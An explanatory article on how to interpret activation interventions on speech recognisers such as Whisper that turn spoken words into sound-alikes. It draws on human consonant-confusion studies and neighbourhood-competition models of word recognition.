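# Meaning or sound? Interpreting interventions on speech models that produce sound-alike words

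## What is an intervention on a speech model, and why do sound-alike outputs need explaining?

A speech model is a neural network that takes recorded speech as input and produces text, or a numerical representation of the speech for other software to use. The network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between input and output. An intervention is a deliberate change to those activations, or to the network's weights, while the model runs. Researchers intervene to learn what a part of the model contributes. If changing the part changes the output, it has some causal role. It is harder to determine what that role is, especially when the new output is a word that sounds like the old one.

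If a speaker says "white lice", a speech recogniser may output "white rice", a more common phrase that sounds similar. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) synthesised 700 sentences that each contained an unlikely word that sounds like a more expected one. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper output the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of them. When the researchers replaced parts of the model's activations with activations from white noise, Whisper output the spoken word in most of those 153 sentences.

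The switch between "lice" and "rice" does not show what the noise removed, because the words differ in their first consonant, their meaning, how common they are and how well they follow "white". The noise could have changed the output by affecting any of these, or perhaps just by disrupting the model. Glazer and colleagues concluded that Whisper's encoder holds "contextual and semantic expectations", which combines two of these explanations, fit with "white" and meaning.

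### Three kinds of speech model

Whisper is an encoder-decoder speech recogniser that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet, as described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. The encoder turns audio into a sequence of vectors. The decoder then produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on both those vectors and the text so far. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". During training, they sometimes gave it the preceding part of the transcript, hoping it would learn to use context to resolve ambiguous audio, so a tendency towards "white rice" is partly by design.

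Self-supervised encoders learn from recordings without transcripts. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, hid about half of the time steps in each recording and trained the network to pick out the true content of a hidden step from among 100 distractors. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, sorted short slices of audio into clusters, then trained the network to predict the cluster of each hidden slice. Both models need fine-tuning on transcribed speech before they can output words. The usual method, connectionist temporal classification, has the network assign a letter or a blank to every time step and then merges the repeats. A model of this type can spell a non-word, which matters for some tests. It has no separate text decoder to supply expectations, but the encoder can do so because filling in hidden audio forces the network to learn something about which sounds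 follow which, as Hsu and colleagues point out.

A speech LLM joins an audio encoder to a large language model. The *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder initialized from Whisper large-v3 and connected to a Qwen language model, which was trained to predict the next text token from the audio and the earlier text. Newer systems keep this design. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) and the *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) both describe an encoder, a language model, and an adapter that converts the encoder's vectors into inputs for the language model. The StepAudio report assigns acoustic abstraction to the encoder and semantics and context to the language-model decoder, but this describes the design, and experiments are needed to test whether the information actually divides this way.

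### From a waveform to a word

A spoken "lice" might last 400 milliseconds. Whisper takes 16,000 samples a second, so it receives the word as 6,400 numbers. A fixed calculation converts these into a spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands (128 in later versions, as *DiCoW* (2025) notes) over windows of 25 milliseconds, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. Each window produces one frame, so the word takes up 40 frames. Two convolutional layers halve that to 20 positions of 20 milliseconds each. If the opening /l/ lasts 60 milliseconds, it covers three positions.

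In the large version of Whisper, each position holds 1,280 numbers and passes through 32 encoder layers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each of the 1,500 positions in the 30-second window draw on all the others. By the upper layers, the three positions where the /l/ occurred can also carry information about "white" and about words still to come. Changing the activations at the moment of a sound can therefore change information about other words too.

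After transcribing "white", the decoder scores every token in its vocabulary, including "lice" and "rice", and converts the scores to probabilities. The simplest procedure is to output the most probable token. Tokens are pieces of spelling, and words that sound alike are often spelled alike.

Qwen2-Audio averages neighbouring encoder positions in pairs before passing them to the language model. The word therefore reaches the language model as ten vectors, each covering 40 milliseconds, and a full 30-second clip as 750 vectors, the count that *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) gives. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform as input instead of a spectrogram, but they also produce one vector every 20 milliseconds.

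### Ways of intervening

Activation patching needs two inputs. The researcher runs the model on a reference input and stores the activation of some component *C*, which may be a whole layer or a single attention unit. The researcher then runs the model on the original input and puts the stored activation in place of the one the model computes. Glazer and colleagues write this as a blend:

$$\tilde{a}_C = (1-\alpha)\,a_C^{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,a_C^{\text{ref}}$$

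With α = 1, the replacement is complete. The choice of reference limits what the experiment can show. A recording of "white rice" in the same voice differs from "white lice" in one consonant, so a swap between the two carries over only that consonant and whatever the model derived from it. A swap with white noise can't isolate the consonant, because white noise differs from "white lice" in everything else too.

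Ablation sets the activation to zero and needs no reference. But zero is not neutral, because later layers may rarely receive that value when the model runs normally.

Steering adds a fixed direction. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, wanted to stop Whisper from inventing text for recordings that contain no speech. They averaged the encoder activations over recordings that did not trigger invented text, subtracted the average over recordings that did, and added the resulting vector *v* at every time step *t* of a chosen layer:

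$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the original activation and α sets the strength. There are few uses of this kind in speech so far. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) lists controlling emotion in synthetic voices and correcting mispronunciations among them.

Concept erasure finds and deletes the directions in a model's activations from which a linear classifier could predict a property, such as which letters are present. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) applied an erasure method called LEACE to two speech LLMs at nine layers at once, so that the models could not recover the property from an untouched layer.

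A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large stock:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets most entries of *z* to zero. The version that Aparin and colleagues used on Whisper small turns 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which 50 are active at a time. The researcher raises or lowers chosen features, converts them all back into 768 numbers and returns the result to the model. The reconstruction is approximate, so the activation changes slightly even when no features are edited.

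Probes are often used alongside these methods, but they are not interventions. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from the activations. The model may not use a property that a probe can read. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) describes this gap in audio-language models for prosody, the melody and stress of speech.

### Signal, sound, form, meaning and predictability

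Papers on speech models use the word "semantic" loosely. The "semantic analysis" in *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) consists of classifying vowel pronunciations and matching features to speech sounds. *Investigating the Effects of Word Substitution Errors on Sentence Embeddings* (2018) splits recognition errors into a phonemic part, due to the acoustic model, and a semantic part, due to the language model, although a language model primarily learns which words tend to follow which. Five levels need separate names here.

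The acoustic signal is the pressure wave, which differs each time the same person says "cat". Speech sounds are the categories that listeners assign to stretches of that wave. "Cat" has three, and "cap" shares the first two. The word form is the whole sequence of sounds as an item of vocabulary, so "dat" doesn't qualify even though it consists of ordinary English sounds. Word meaning is what the word stands for, and "cat" is close in meaning to "dog" though the two words share no sounds. "Rat" resembles "cat" in both sound and meaning, because the words differ by one consonant and both name small furry mammals. If an intervention turns "cat" into "rat", we cannot tell from the error alone which resemblance mattered.

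Contextual predictability is how probable a word is given the words around it. It is often related to meaning, since talk of a vet makes both "cat" and "dog" more likely. But "dogs" is almost certain after "raining cats and", even though the phrase is about heavy rain, and a model can learn this from word sequences alone. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (2026) found effects of predictability in both Whisper's encoder and its decoder for English phrases made of a verb plus "up". An encoder's sensitivity to context therefore does not prove that it represents meaning.

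### Five explanations of a sound-alike shift

When an intervention moves a model's output between "lice" and "rice", at least five things may have happened:

1. Altered sound encoding: the model's representation of the consonant moved towards or away from /r/.
2. Altered competition among word forms: the consonant stayed as it was, but the balance between similar vocabulary items changed.
3. Altered contextual expectation: "white" began to pull more or less strongly towards "rice".
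4. Altered meaning: the representation of what the word stands for changed.
5. Non-specific damage: the intervention disturbed the computation, and any disturbance of similar size would have done the same.

In transcription, non-specific damage is the default. A standard way to see why is to split the evidence for a word *w* into two parts, as older recognisers did explicitly:

$$\log P(w \mid \text{audio, context}) = \log P(\text{audio} \mid w) + \log P(w \mid \text{context}) + \text{constant}$$

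Modern networks do not keep the two parts in separate places, but their output still has to reflect both. Suppose the speaker says "rice" and the totals, with invented numbers, are 0 for "rice", −2 for "lice" and −20 for "table". A disturbance then adds random error to each total, independently and with a standard deviation of 2. "Lice" overtakes "rice" about one time in four, and "table" does so less than once in a billion. Nearly every error is a sound-alike, although the disturbance carried no information about sounds, words or meanings, because the surviving audio evidence still favours similar words. Only damage that removes most of that evidence should break the pattern.

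Speech recognisers often produce sound-alike words without any intervention. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that 63.7% of the wrong words in one system's transcripts had some phonetic similarity to the right word, another 4.8% were phonetically identical to it, and 31.5% were not similar. A researcher who finds mostly sound-alike errors after an intervention is therefore seeing roughly the same pattern that existed before it.

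If the errors come only from damage to the model, other disturbances of equal size should produce the same mixture of errors. This is worth testing because the result is hard to predict. When Billa erased 159 random dimensions from the speech LLM Ultravox, accuracy on a commonsense test fell from 70.4% to 58.6%. Among text models, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that in Qwen three comparison directions of equal length had larger effects than the direction under study, while in Llama none had nearly as large an effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that random directions of matched size had almost no effect.

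If an intervention alters how a model encodes a consonant, the effect should appear wherever that consonant occurs. Moving /l/ towards /r/ should turn "lake" into "rake" and the meaningless syllable "la" into "ra", whatever the sentence. The clearest candidate for such an intervention comes from Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, who subtracted a self-supervised model's representation of [t] from that of [d] and obtained a direction for voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds. Adding this direction to [p] gives something close to [b]. However, they measured the effect of such directions on resynthesised audio, not on the words a recogniser outputs.

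If sound-alike outputs come from competition among word forms, only real words can replace the target, so "lice" can turn into "rice" but "la" should stay "la". The shift should also be larger when the target has more similar words and when those words are more frequent. Whisper is poorly suited to testing this explanation because it was trained on ordinary transcripts and may turn "la" into a real word anyway. Fine-tuned encoders that spell letter by letter are better suited.

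To isolate contextual expectation, a researcher can place the same recording of "lice" after "white" and after a neutral lead-in such as "the next word is". If expectation is responsible, the intervention should change the output after "white" but have little effect after the neutral lead-in. Poorer sound encoding can also look like stronger expectation, because context can make up for some of the lost sound information. *On the Role of Encoder Depth* (2026) removed layers from Whisper's encoder and found that a language model with light additional training could repair part of the loss, which the paper attributes to the language model's vocabulary, grammar and knowledge of context.

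Meaning is the hardest of the five to demonstrate in a transcript, because the words that would reveal it often don't match the audio. A model won't transcribe a clear recording of "cat" as "dog". The test has to compare words that fit the audio equally well. If an intervention alters meaning, it should change "cat" to "rat" more often than to "mat" in a neutral sentence, with acoustic confusability and word frequency matched. Among lower-scoring candidates, the score of "dog" should also rise relative to that of "log", even if neither word appears in the transcript.

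## Which speech sounds are confused with which, and what errors does that predict?

A researcher comparing "cat" turning into "rat" with "cat" turning into "mat" has to know how easily /k/ is misheard as /r/ and as /m/. Phoneticians measure this by playing syllables in noise and counting what listeners report. The counts predict which wrong words should appear if the only change is that part of the sound is lost.

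### Miller and Nicely's sixteen consonants

Miller and Nicely (1955), in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, tested 16 consonants: /p t k f s b d g v z m n/, the first sounds of "thin", "she" and "there", and the last sound of "beige". Each came before the first vowel of "father", making nonsense syllables such as "pa" and "sha". In each condition, each of five women read out 200 syllables in random order while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if necessary. This produced 4,000 responses per condition, about 250 for each consonant.

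There were 17 conditions. Some filtered out high or low frequencies, and six used different levels of white noise, with the speech ranging from 12 decibels (dB) above the noise to 18 dB below it. Speech 12 dB below the noise has about a sixteenth of its power. The researchers set these levels by the vowel, which is louder than the consonant, so the consonants were quieter relative to the noise than these figures indicate.

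A smaller test at −12 dB used only six consonants. Rows show what the talker said and columns what the listeners wrote:

| Spoken | p | t | k | b | d | g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 117 | 58 | 115 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 316 |
| t | 74 | 101 | 103 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 296 |
| k | 105 | 109 | 153 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 384 |
| b | 13 | 9 | 10 | 217 | 45 | 26 | 320 |
| d | 3 | 4 | 5 | 47 | 200 | 117 | 376 |
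| g | 3 | 11 | 8 | 45 | 147 | 94 | 308 |

Listeners who heard /p/ wrote /k/ almost as often as /p/, but rarely wrote /b/. Over the whole table, they got the voicing right 94% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They got the place of articulation (lips, middle or back of the mouth) right 46% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Percentages like these are hard to compare, because features with fewer values are easier to guess. Miller and Nicely therefore calculated how much information about each feature reached the listener:

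$$T(x;y) = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,\log_2 \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the talker produced value *i* of a feature, $p_j$ the probability that the listener reported value *j*, and $p_{ij}$ the probability of both together. *T* is zero when the responses have nothing to do with the sounds. Dividing it by its maximum gives the share of the information that got through. For the full set of 16 consonants, the shares were:

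| Feature | −12 dB | −6 dB | 0 dB | +6 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing | 52% | 81% | 95% | 96% |
| Nasality (/m/, /n/) | 49% | 73% | 91% | 100% |
| Affrication (hissing or friction noise) | 7% | 28% | 62% | 78% |
| Duration (long hisses such as /s/) | 11% | 31% | 60% | 78% |
| Place | 4% | 16% | 37% | 55% |

Miller and Nicely explain the order by frequency. White noise covers the high-frequency parts of speech first because they are weak. Vocal-fold vibration and nasal resonance survive because they have strong low-frequency energy. Listeners identify place of articulation from higher frequencies, using a short burst of noise when the mouth opens and a glide in the second resonance of the following vowel. The glide is fairly audible after /b/ but much harder to hear after /p/, where it happens during a puff of breath before the vocal folds start to vibrate. Accordingly, listeners identified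 /b/ 68% of the time and /p/ only 37%.

The ranking does not hold for all talkers and listeners. In *50 Years Late*, Lovitt and Allen (2006) repeated the noise conditions, playing recordings of 18 talkers to 23 listeners who had an hour's training. The results for nasality, affrication and duration were similar to those from 1955, but listeners now identified place better than voicing. Lovitt and Allen attribute the difference to the participants, because the women in the 1955 study knew one another's voices and had trained heavily.

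When Miller and Nicely removed high frequencies from speech, listeners made the same pattern of errors as in noise. When they removed low frequencies, the errors scattered almost at random across the confusion matrix, because most of the consonant's energy was gone. This matters for interpreting interventions, because damage to a signal can produce either sound-alike errors or scattered ones, depending on which part of the signal remains.

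They also rewrote English passages using five consonants instead of the 16, which removed distinctions of place and duration, and read them aloud. Over a clear line, the result sounded like a strong dialect or a speech defect. With everything above 1,000 Hz filtered out, it sounded just like normal speech filtered the same way. Noise at about 0 dB had a similar effect. Deleting place on purpose and adding noise therefore sounded the same to listeners, so if an intervention on a model turns /p/ into /t/ and /k/ but seldom into /b/, that pattern alone is no evidence that the intervention acted on place specifically.

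### From confused sounds to confused words

A matrix of single sounds yields a prediction for whole words if one lines up the sounds of the two words and multiplies:

$$P(w' \mid w) \approx \prod_i P(s'_i \mid s_i)$$

For "pan" heard as "tan", the three factors are the probabilities of hearing /p/ as /t/, the vowel as itself, and /n/ as itself. In the six-consonant table, the first is 18% (58/316). The corresponding figure is 36% (115/316) for "can" and 4% (14/316) for "ban". If listeners get the vowel right 95% of the time and the final /n/ 90% of the time (both invented figures), multiplying the three factors predicts 32% for "pan" itself, 31% for "can", 16% for "tan" and 4% for "ban". The last two factors are the same for all four words, so the ranking depends only on the first consonant.

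Multiplying the probabilities assumes that mishearing one sound doesn't change the chances of mishearing the others. This is false for at least three reasons. Part of the evidence for /b/ is in the vowel after it, so noise over the vowel makes both harder to identify. A burst of noise can cover two neighbouring sounds. And listeners prefer real words, which makes some combinations of errors more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. The confusion table also needs an extra row and column for sounds that are added or dropped, as when "pan" becomes "an".

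Miller and Nicely's set contains neither /r/ nor /l/, so we can't use it to predict errors between "rice" and "lice". *Patterns of English phoneme confusions by native and non-native listeners* (Cutler, Weber and colleagues, 2004) covers both sounds. Its 645 syllables combine 24 consonants and 15 vowels, with the consonant first or last. One woman recorded them, and the researchers added the babble of six other speakers at 0, 8 and 16 dB. Sixteen Americans and 16 Dutch speakers of English identified the sounds by clicking on example words. *Consonant And Vowel Confusion Patterns By American English Listeners* (Weber and Smits, 2003), which analyses the same American responses, reports that the Americans identified 49% of the consonants correctly at 0 dB.

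At that level the Americans reported an initial /l/ as /r/ in 2.1% of trials and never reported an initial /r/ as /l/. With 240 trials per consonant, that is five errors against none, too few to establish that the confusion runs in only one direction. They more often reported /l/ as /m/ (12.5% of trials) or /n/ (5%). If only the sounds mattered, "lice" in babble should be misheard as "mice" about six times as often as "rice", and as "nice" more than twice as often as "rice". When Whisper writes "white rice" for "white lice", the error does resemble the spoken word, but American listeners' confusions in babble would favour "mice".

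These figures depend on the listeners. Cutler (2005), in *The lexical statistics*, notes that second-language listeners may be unable to tell "write" from "light" because their first language does not separate the two sounds. Similarly, a recogniser's training recordings affect which sounds it can distinguish, and there is no reason to expect those recordings to match the speech the 16 Americans had heard.

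### Three ways to measure how close two words sound

The simplest measure is phoneme edit distance, the smallest number of sounds that have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one word into another. It needs no listening data, but it treats all replacements as equal. *Discovering consistent word confusions in noise* (2021) counts 77 other English words that are a single change away from "bore", and edit distance puts them all equally far from it.

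Distinctive-feature distance counts the features on which two sounds differ. *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Comparison with Human Perception Results* (Kong, Choi and Shattuck-Hufnagel, 2016) uses about 24 features, each of which can be positive, negative or unspecified. With Miller and Nicely's five features, /p/ differs from /m/ on two and from /z/ on four, and these distances seem sensible. But /p/ differs from /t/, /k/ and /b/ on one feature each, even though Miller and Nicely's listeners wrote /k/ for /p/ eight times as often as they wrote /b/. Fixing this would require weighting the features, and the weights would have to come from confusion data.

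A confusion-based distance uses the data directly. One common form is the negative logarithm of the confusion probability, so that a rarer confusion counts as a greater distance. For /p/ at the start of a word, the three measures compare as follows:

| /p/ reported as | Edit distance | Features that differ | White noise, −12 dB | Babble, 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /k/ | 1 | 1 | 36% (1.5 bits) | 4.6% (4.4 bits) |
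| /t/ | 1 | 1 | 18% (2.4 bits) | 2.9% (5.1 bits) |
| /b/ | 1 | 1 | 4% (4.5 bits) | 6.7% (3.9 bits) |

Miller and Nicely's (1955) white-noise figures predict that "pan" will become "can" far more often than "ban", whereas Cutler and colleagues' babble figures predict "ban" slightly more often than "can". Some of this difference may be due to the choice of answers. Miller and Nicely's listeners had only six, and /h/ was not one of them, but listeners in babble reported /p/ as /h/ more often than as anything else, in 39% of trials. Even so, how acoustically confusable two words are depends on the kind of noise.

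The measures can also disagree about which of two words is closer. "Ban" is one replacement away from "pan", and "ham" is two. In the babble data, listeners reported the vowel of "pan" correctly in 80.5% of trials, and a final /n/ correctly in 59.6% and as /m/ in 12.5%. Multiplying the rates for all three sounds in each word gives 3.2% for "ban" and 3.9% for "ham". A study that matched its words on edit distance would treat "ham" as less similar to "pan" than "ban" is, although the sound-by-sound prediction is that "ham" is a slightly more likely error.

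Confusion-based distance has its own drawbacks. It is not symmetrical, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though the asymmetry is useful for predicting errors in one direction. In the six-consonant table, listeners wrote /d/ for /g/ in 48% of trials and /g/ for /d/ in 31%. An error that never occurred, such as /r/ reported as /l/, gives an infinite distance, so the researcher has to add a small count to every cell. Even zero errors in 240 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

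### Words that listeners actually misheard

Researchers can check such predictions against collections of misheard words. Marxer, Barker and Cooke (2016), in *A corpus of noise-induced word misperceptions for English*, played words in noise to 212 listeners in more than 300,000 presentations and found 3,207 recordings that many people misheard in the same way. For each recording, the corpus contains the speech, the noise, all the responses and the phonemes of the spoken and reported words. A researcher can play a model the exact mixture that misled people and see whether it makes the same mistake.

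Mishearings also depend on the listener's knowledge of the language. Garcia Lecumberri, Barker and colleagues (2021), in *language effects in noise induced word misperceptions*, point out that errors in noise experiments reflect both the masking of the signal and the listener's experience of the language. To separate these effects, they compared over 5,000 misperceptions in Spanish and English. *Spoken Word Recognition Errors in Speech Audiometry*, a Dutch hearing-test study, examined 1,957 errors in which listeners got a single sound of a short word wrong. It compared the wrong consonants with predictions based on auditory similarity, vocabulary and frequency. For listeners with normal hearing, the predictions from auditory similarity were the furthest from the observed errors, with a mean distance of 1.30, against 1.07 for vocabulary and 1.03 for frequency.

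So a confusion matrix from nonsense syllables is a baseline for the sounds alone. Errors on real words will differ from it even without an intervention, partly because common and rare words compete. The position of the sound also matters. In the Dutch data, 64% of the errors fell on the first consonant, 30% on the last and only 6% on the vowel, a difference that edit distance doesn't account for.

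### Do machines confuse the same sounds?

Loweimi, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models*, trained several networks to recognise phones (individual speech sounds) in read English, with error rates as low as 12.3%. The networks confused consonants like /p/ and /t/ with consonants like /f/ and /s/, and vowels with diphthongs and with sounds such as /l/ and /r/. Adding layers that track longer stretches of speech reduced errors but left the most common confusions in place. Systems with a fixed spectrogram-like input showed a similar pattern, so Loweimi and colleagues attributed it to the sounds themselves.

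In heavy noise, recognisers' errors stop resembling human errors, so a human confusion matrix would not predict them. Kong and colleagues tested 20 listeners and two recognisers, an older statistical one and a neural network, on consonants between two vowels. Like the listeners, the neural network made most of its errors on place and fewest on voicing, but it made more errors overall and began making them at milder noise levels. At around −10 dB, the listeners' errors still mostly kept the voicing of the original consonant, but the recognisers' errors did not. At the worst noise levels, both recognisers reported mostly /s/, whatever the consonant had been, perhaps because white noise resembles a hiss.

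Newer models show a different bias, towards the standard pronunciation. *PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 speech models on mispronounced words. On one set of recordings by second-language speakers, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash had the lowest phone error rate, 20.5%, but it reported the standard sound for 72% of the sounds that annotators had marked as mispronounced. OpenAI's GPT-Audio-1.5 did so for 65%, and a phone recogniser from the wav2vec 2.0 family for 57%. Trained annotators who transcribed 100 of the utterances again also wrote the standard sound for 49% of the marked sounds in them. They disagreed with the original transcription on 18% of phones overall, so the reference transcriptions of accented speech are uncertain too.

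Shi and colleagues also report a feature-weighted error rate, which penalises confusions between similar sounds less than confusions between dissimilar ones. Gemini's was 9.6%, again the lowest. A model can score well on this measure and still miss most of the unexpected sounds, because the expected sound is usually similar to the spoken one. When a model does detect a substitution, its output often agrees with human judgement. In *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation* (2023), the recogniser's most common replacement for a given phoneme in accented English matched the annotators' in most cases.

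Full recognisers also make different kinds of errors from people. With Arabic speech in noise, Whisper left out 7% of words, replaced 18% and inserted 19%, according to *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*. Sighted listeners with normal hearing left out 19%, replaced 12% and inserted 6%. People often say nothing when they can't make out a word, whereas Whisper tends to write something. In an experiment with English speech by Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff, described by the science news service idw, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions, while Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences with the wrong content.

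### Why a model needs its own matrix

Human confusions are therefore a poor substitute for measurements on the model under study. Suppose a researcher disturbs Whisper's encoder and "lice" becomes "rice" more often than it becomes "mice". This needs no special explanation if Whisper also confuses /l/ with /r/ more than with /m/ in ordinary noise, which can only be checked against its own confusion matrix. A researcher who compared the result only with the American listeners' figures could mistake it for a departure from acoustics, and perhaps for evidence of expectation or meaning.

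Confusions between sounds need to be measured at several noise levels. Miller and Nicely's listeners got 313 of 4,000 syllables right at −18 dB, hardly more than the 250 expected from guessing, and 3,634 right at +12 dB. Neither confusion matrix reveals much about which sounds resemble each other. In *Consonant recognition and the articulation index*, Allen plotted each confusion in their 1955 data as a curve against noise level, and found that this defines groups of similar sounds more reliably than any single matrix. In data shown in *The role of cue enhancement and frequency fine-tuning* (Abavisani and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2019), the error rate for a recording of /p/ typically rises from 25% to 75% over just 6 dB. The level at which this happens differs between recordings, so at one fixed level listeners would recognise some recordings almost perfectly and be unable to recognise others.

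Graded noise also allows a fair comparison. If an intervention cuts the model's consonant accuracy to 60%, the relevant confusion matrix is the one from the noise level that also cuts it to 60%. If the two matrices agree, the intervention affects the sounds in the same way as ordinary noise. Otherwise, the cells that differ show which confusions to examine.

Such measurements are feasible. *(SimPhon Speech Test)* (2025) reports phoneme confusion matrices for a speech recogniser under simulated noise and hearing loss, with substitutions familiar from human listeners. These matrices are easiest to obtain from models that can spell nonsense syllables. This is harder with word-based recognisers. Google's speech-to-text system could not output syllables such as "pa", so *Automatic Estimation of Intelligibility Measure for Consonants in Speech* (2020) accepted any word that contained the right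 consonant before a suitable vowel. A cleaner option for Whisper would be to compare the probabilities its decoder gives to a fixed list of words, such as "lice", "rice", "mice" and "nice", after a neutral lead-in.

Even then, a model's own matrix reflects more than acoustics. Whisper's confusions in noise already include its bias toward common words, which a study may want to test for. Human responses to nonsense syllables are largely free of that bias, so they are a useful second predictor in a statistical test, alongside the model's matrix. They should be collected in the same kind of noise as the model's confusions, because white noise and babble affect /p/ so differently. This can now be done online, without months of work by a trained crew. *Web-based psychoacoustics* gathered consonant confusions from 295 people this way, at a noise level where they identified 66% of the consonants.

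## How do similar-sounding words compete for recognition?

Confusion matrices cover single sounds, but listeners usually report words, so a misheard sound may not cause an error if the result isn't a word. If noise makes the /p/ of "pan" sound like /k/, the listener hears "can". The same change turns "perch" into "kerch", which isn't a word, so the listener will probably settle on "perch".

Two words are phonological neighbours if adding, removing or replacing one sound turns one into the other. The neighbours of "cat" include "scat", "at", "fat", "cot" and "cab". A word's neighbourhood density is its number of neighbours, and some studies weight each neighbour by how common it is. English listeners generally take longer to recognise words with many neighbours and make more mistakes on them.

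### The neighbourhood activation model

According to *Universal Features in Phonological Neighbor Networks*, researchers broadly agree that hearing a word activates similar words in memory, that common words become more active than rare ones, and that the active words then compete. Theories differ mainly in how they measure similarity. Luce and Pisoni's neighbourhood activation model, which they presented in full in *Recognizing spoken words* (1998), measures it with confusion data.

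Goldinger, Luce and Pisoni (1989), in *Priming Lexical Neighbors of Spoken Words*, describe the steps. A spoken word activates all sound patterns that resemble it, whether or not they are words. The patterns that are words then activate one "decision unit" each. A unit's output depends on how well its word fits the sound, how common the word is and how active the other units are. The model gives the probability of identifying a spoken word *s* with neighbours *j* as:

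$$P(\text{identify } s) = \frac{S_s\, f_s}{S_s\, f_s + \sum_j N_j\, f_j}$$

Here $S_s$ is the probability of hearing the word's sounds correctly, $N_j$ is the probability of hearing them as the sounds of neighbour *j*, and each *f* weights a word by how common it is. Both probabilities come from the sound-by-sound multiplication in the previous section, which gave 0.32 for "pan", 0.31 for "can", 0.16 for "tan" and 0.04 for "ban".

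With the same assumptions, "perch" also gets 0.32. Its only competitor among words that begin with /p t k b d g/ and otherwise sound the same is "birch", at 0.04. Leaving out names such as "Dan" and neighbours that differ later in the word, the rule gives:

| Spoken word | Competitors | All words equally common | "Can" twice as common as the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pan" | "can", "tan", "ban" | 39% | 28% |
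| "perch" | "birch" | 89% | 89% |

The listener hears the two words equally well. "Perch" does better because "kerch" and "terch" are not available as answers.

### What the experiments found

Luce and Pisoni computed neighbourhoods from a dictionary of 20,000 transcribed words. *Phonological Neighborhood Effects in Spoken Word Perception and Production* (Vitevitch and Luce, 2016) describes their main experiment in detail. Listeners heard more than 800 consonant-vowel-consonant words in white noise and typed what they heard. The researchers had already measured how often listeners confused these sounds in the same noise, mostly with nonsense syllables. They treated every word of this shape as a possible neighbour of every other, so even "pick" counted slightly as a competitor of "cat". Listeners identified words less accurately when the predicted competition was stronger, either because more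 words were similar or because the similar words were more common.

Two further experiments used clear speech and the simpler one-sound definition of a neighbour. Listeners either decided whether each item was a word or repeated it aloud as fast as they could. Higher density slowed them in both tasks, but Goldinger and colleagues note that the frequency of the word and its neighbours had little effect on repetition. The model therefore applies frequency as a bias towards common words at the decision stage, not while words are becoming active. Density and frequency can have separate effects, so a study of a speech model should measure both.

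Density also predicts mistakes outside the laboratory. Vitevitch compared words from a published collection of everyday mishearings with randomly chosen words of similar length and the same part of speech. The misheard words had more neighbours.

These results do not prove that one-sound neighbours cause the difficulty. In *Many neighborhoods*, Gahl and Strand (2016) point out that words with shared sounds also tend to sound alike overall and to need similar mouth movements. The one-sound rule may just be a stand-in for one of these similarities. It is a fairly good stand-in. When listeners heard a nonsense word and said the first real word that came to mind, over 70% of their answers differed from it by one sound.

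### Why density can help with nonwords and speaking

Words with many neighbours are usually made of common sounds in common combinations, which should make them easier to process. Across 1,041 short English words, neighbourhood density and the summed frequency of each word's sounds correlated at 0.61. Vitevitch and Luce (1998), in *When Words Compete*, tested whether these two properties have opposite effects.

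In one experiment, 30 people repeated spoken syllables as quickly as they could. Each person heard either 150 words or 240 nonwords. Half the items of each kind were "dense", with many neighbours (similar-sounding words) and common sounds, and the other half were "sparse", with fewer neighbours and rarer sounds. People repeated the dense words more slowly than the sparse ones, but they repeated the dense nonwords faster than the sparse ones. Accuracy was 87% or 88% in every condition, so the difference was only in speed.

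Vitevitch and Luce explain this with two levels of processing. A real word strongly activates its own entry in memory, which then competes with the entries for similar words. A nonword such as "keek" has no entry, so whole words compete less and the advantage of familiar sound sequences shows. *Probabilistic Phonotactics and Neighborhood Activation in Spoken Word Recognition* (Vitevitch and Luce, 1999) reports six further experiments in support of this account. Vitevitch and Luce suggest that the task also matters, because listeners who hear only nonwords, or who have to identify single sounds, may rely less on whole words.

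This complicates using nonwords as a comparison in studies of speech models. If "lice" changes more than "la" after an intervention, the cause could be competition between words or a difference in how common the two items' sound sequences are. The nonwords therefore need to match the words in sound-sequence frequency too.

The effect of density is usually reversed in speaking. English speakers name pictures faster when the word has many neighbours. They have more tip-of-the-tongue failures on words with few neighbours, and make more errors on those words in tongue twisters such as "peach balm bull pig". In Gary Dell's model of speech production, the intended word activates its sounds, which pass activation back to other words that contain them. These neighbours can then strengthen the sounds they share with the intended word. A speaker has already chosen the word, so does not have to reject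 its neighbours as a listener does.

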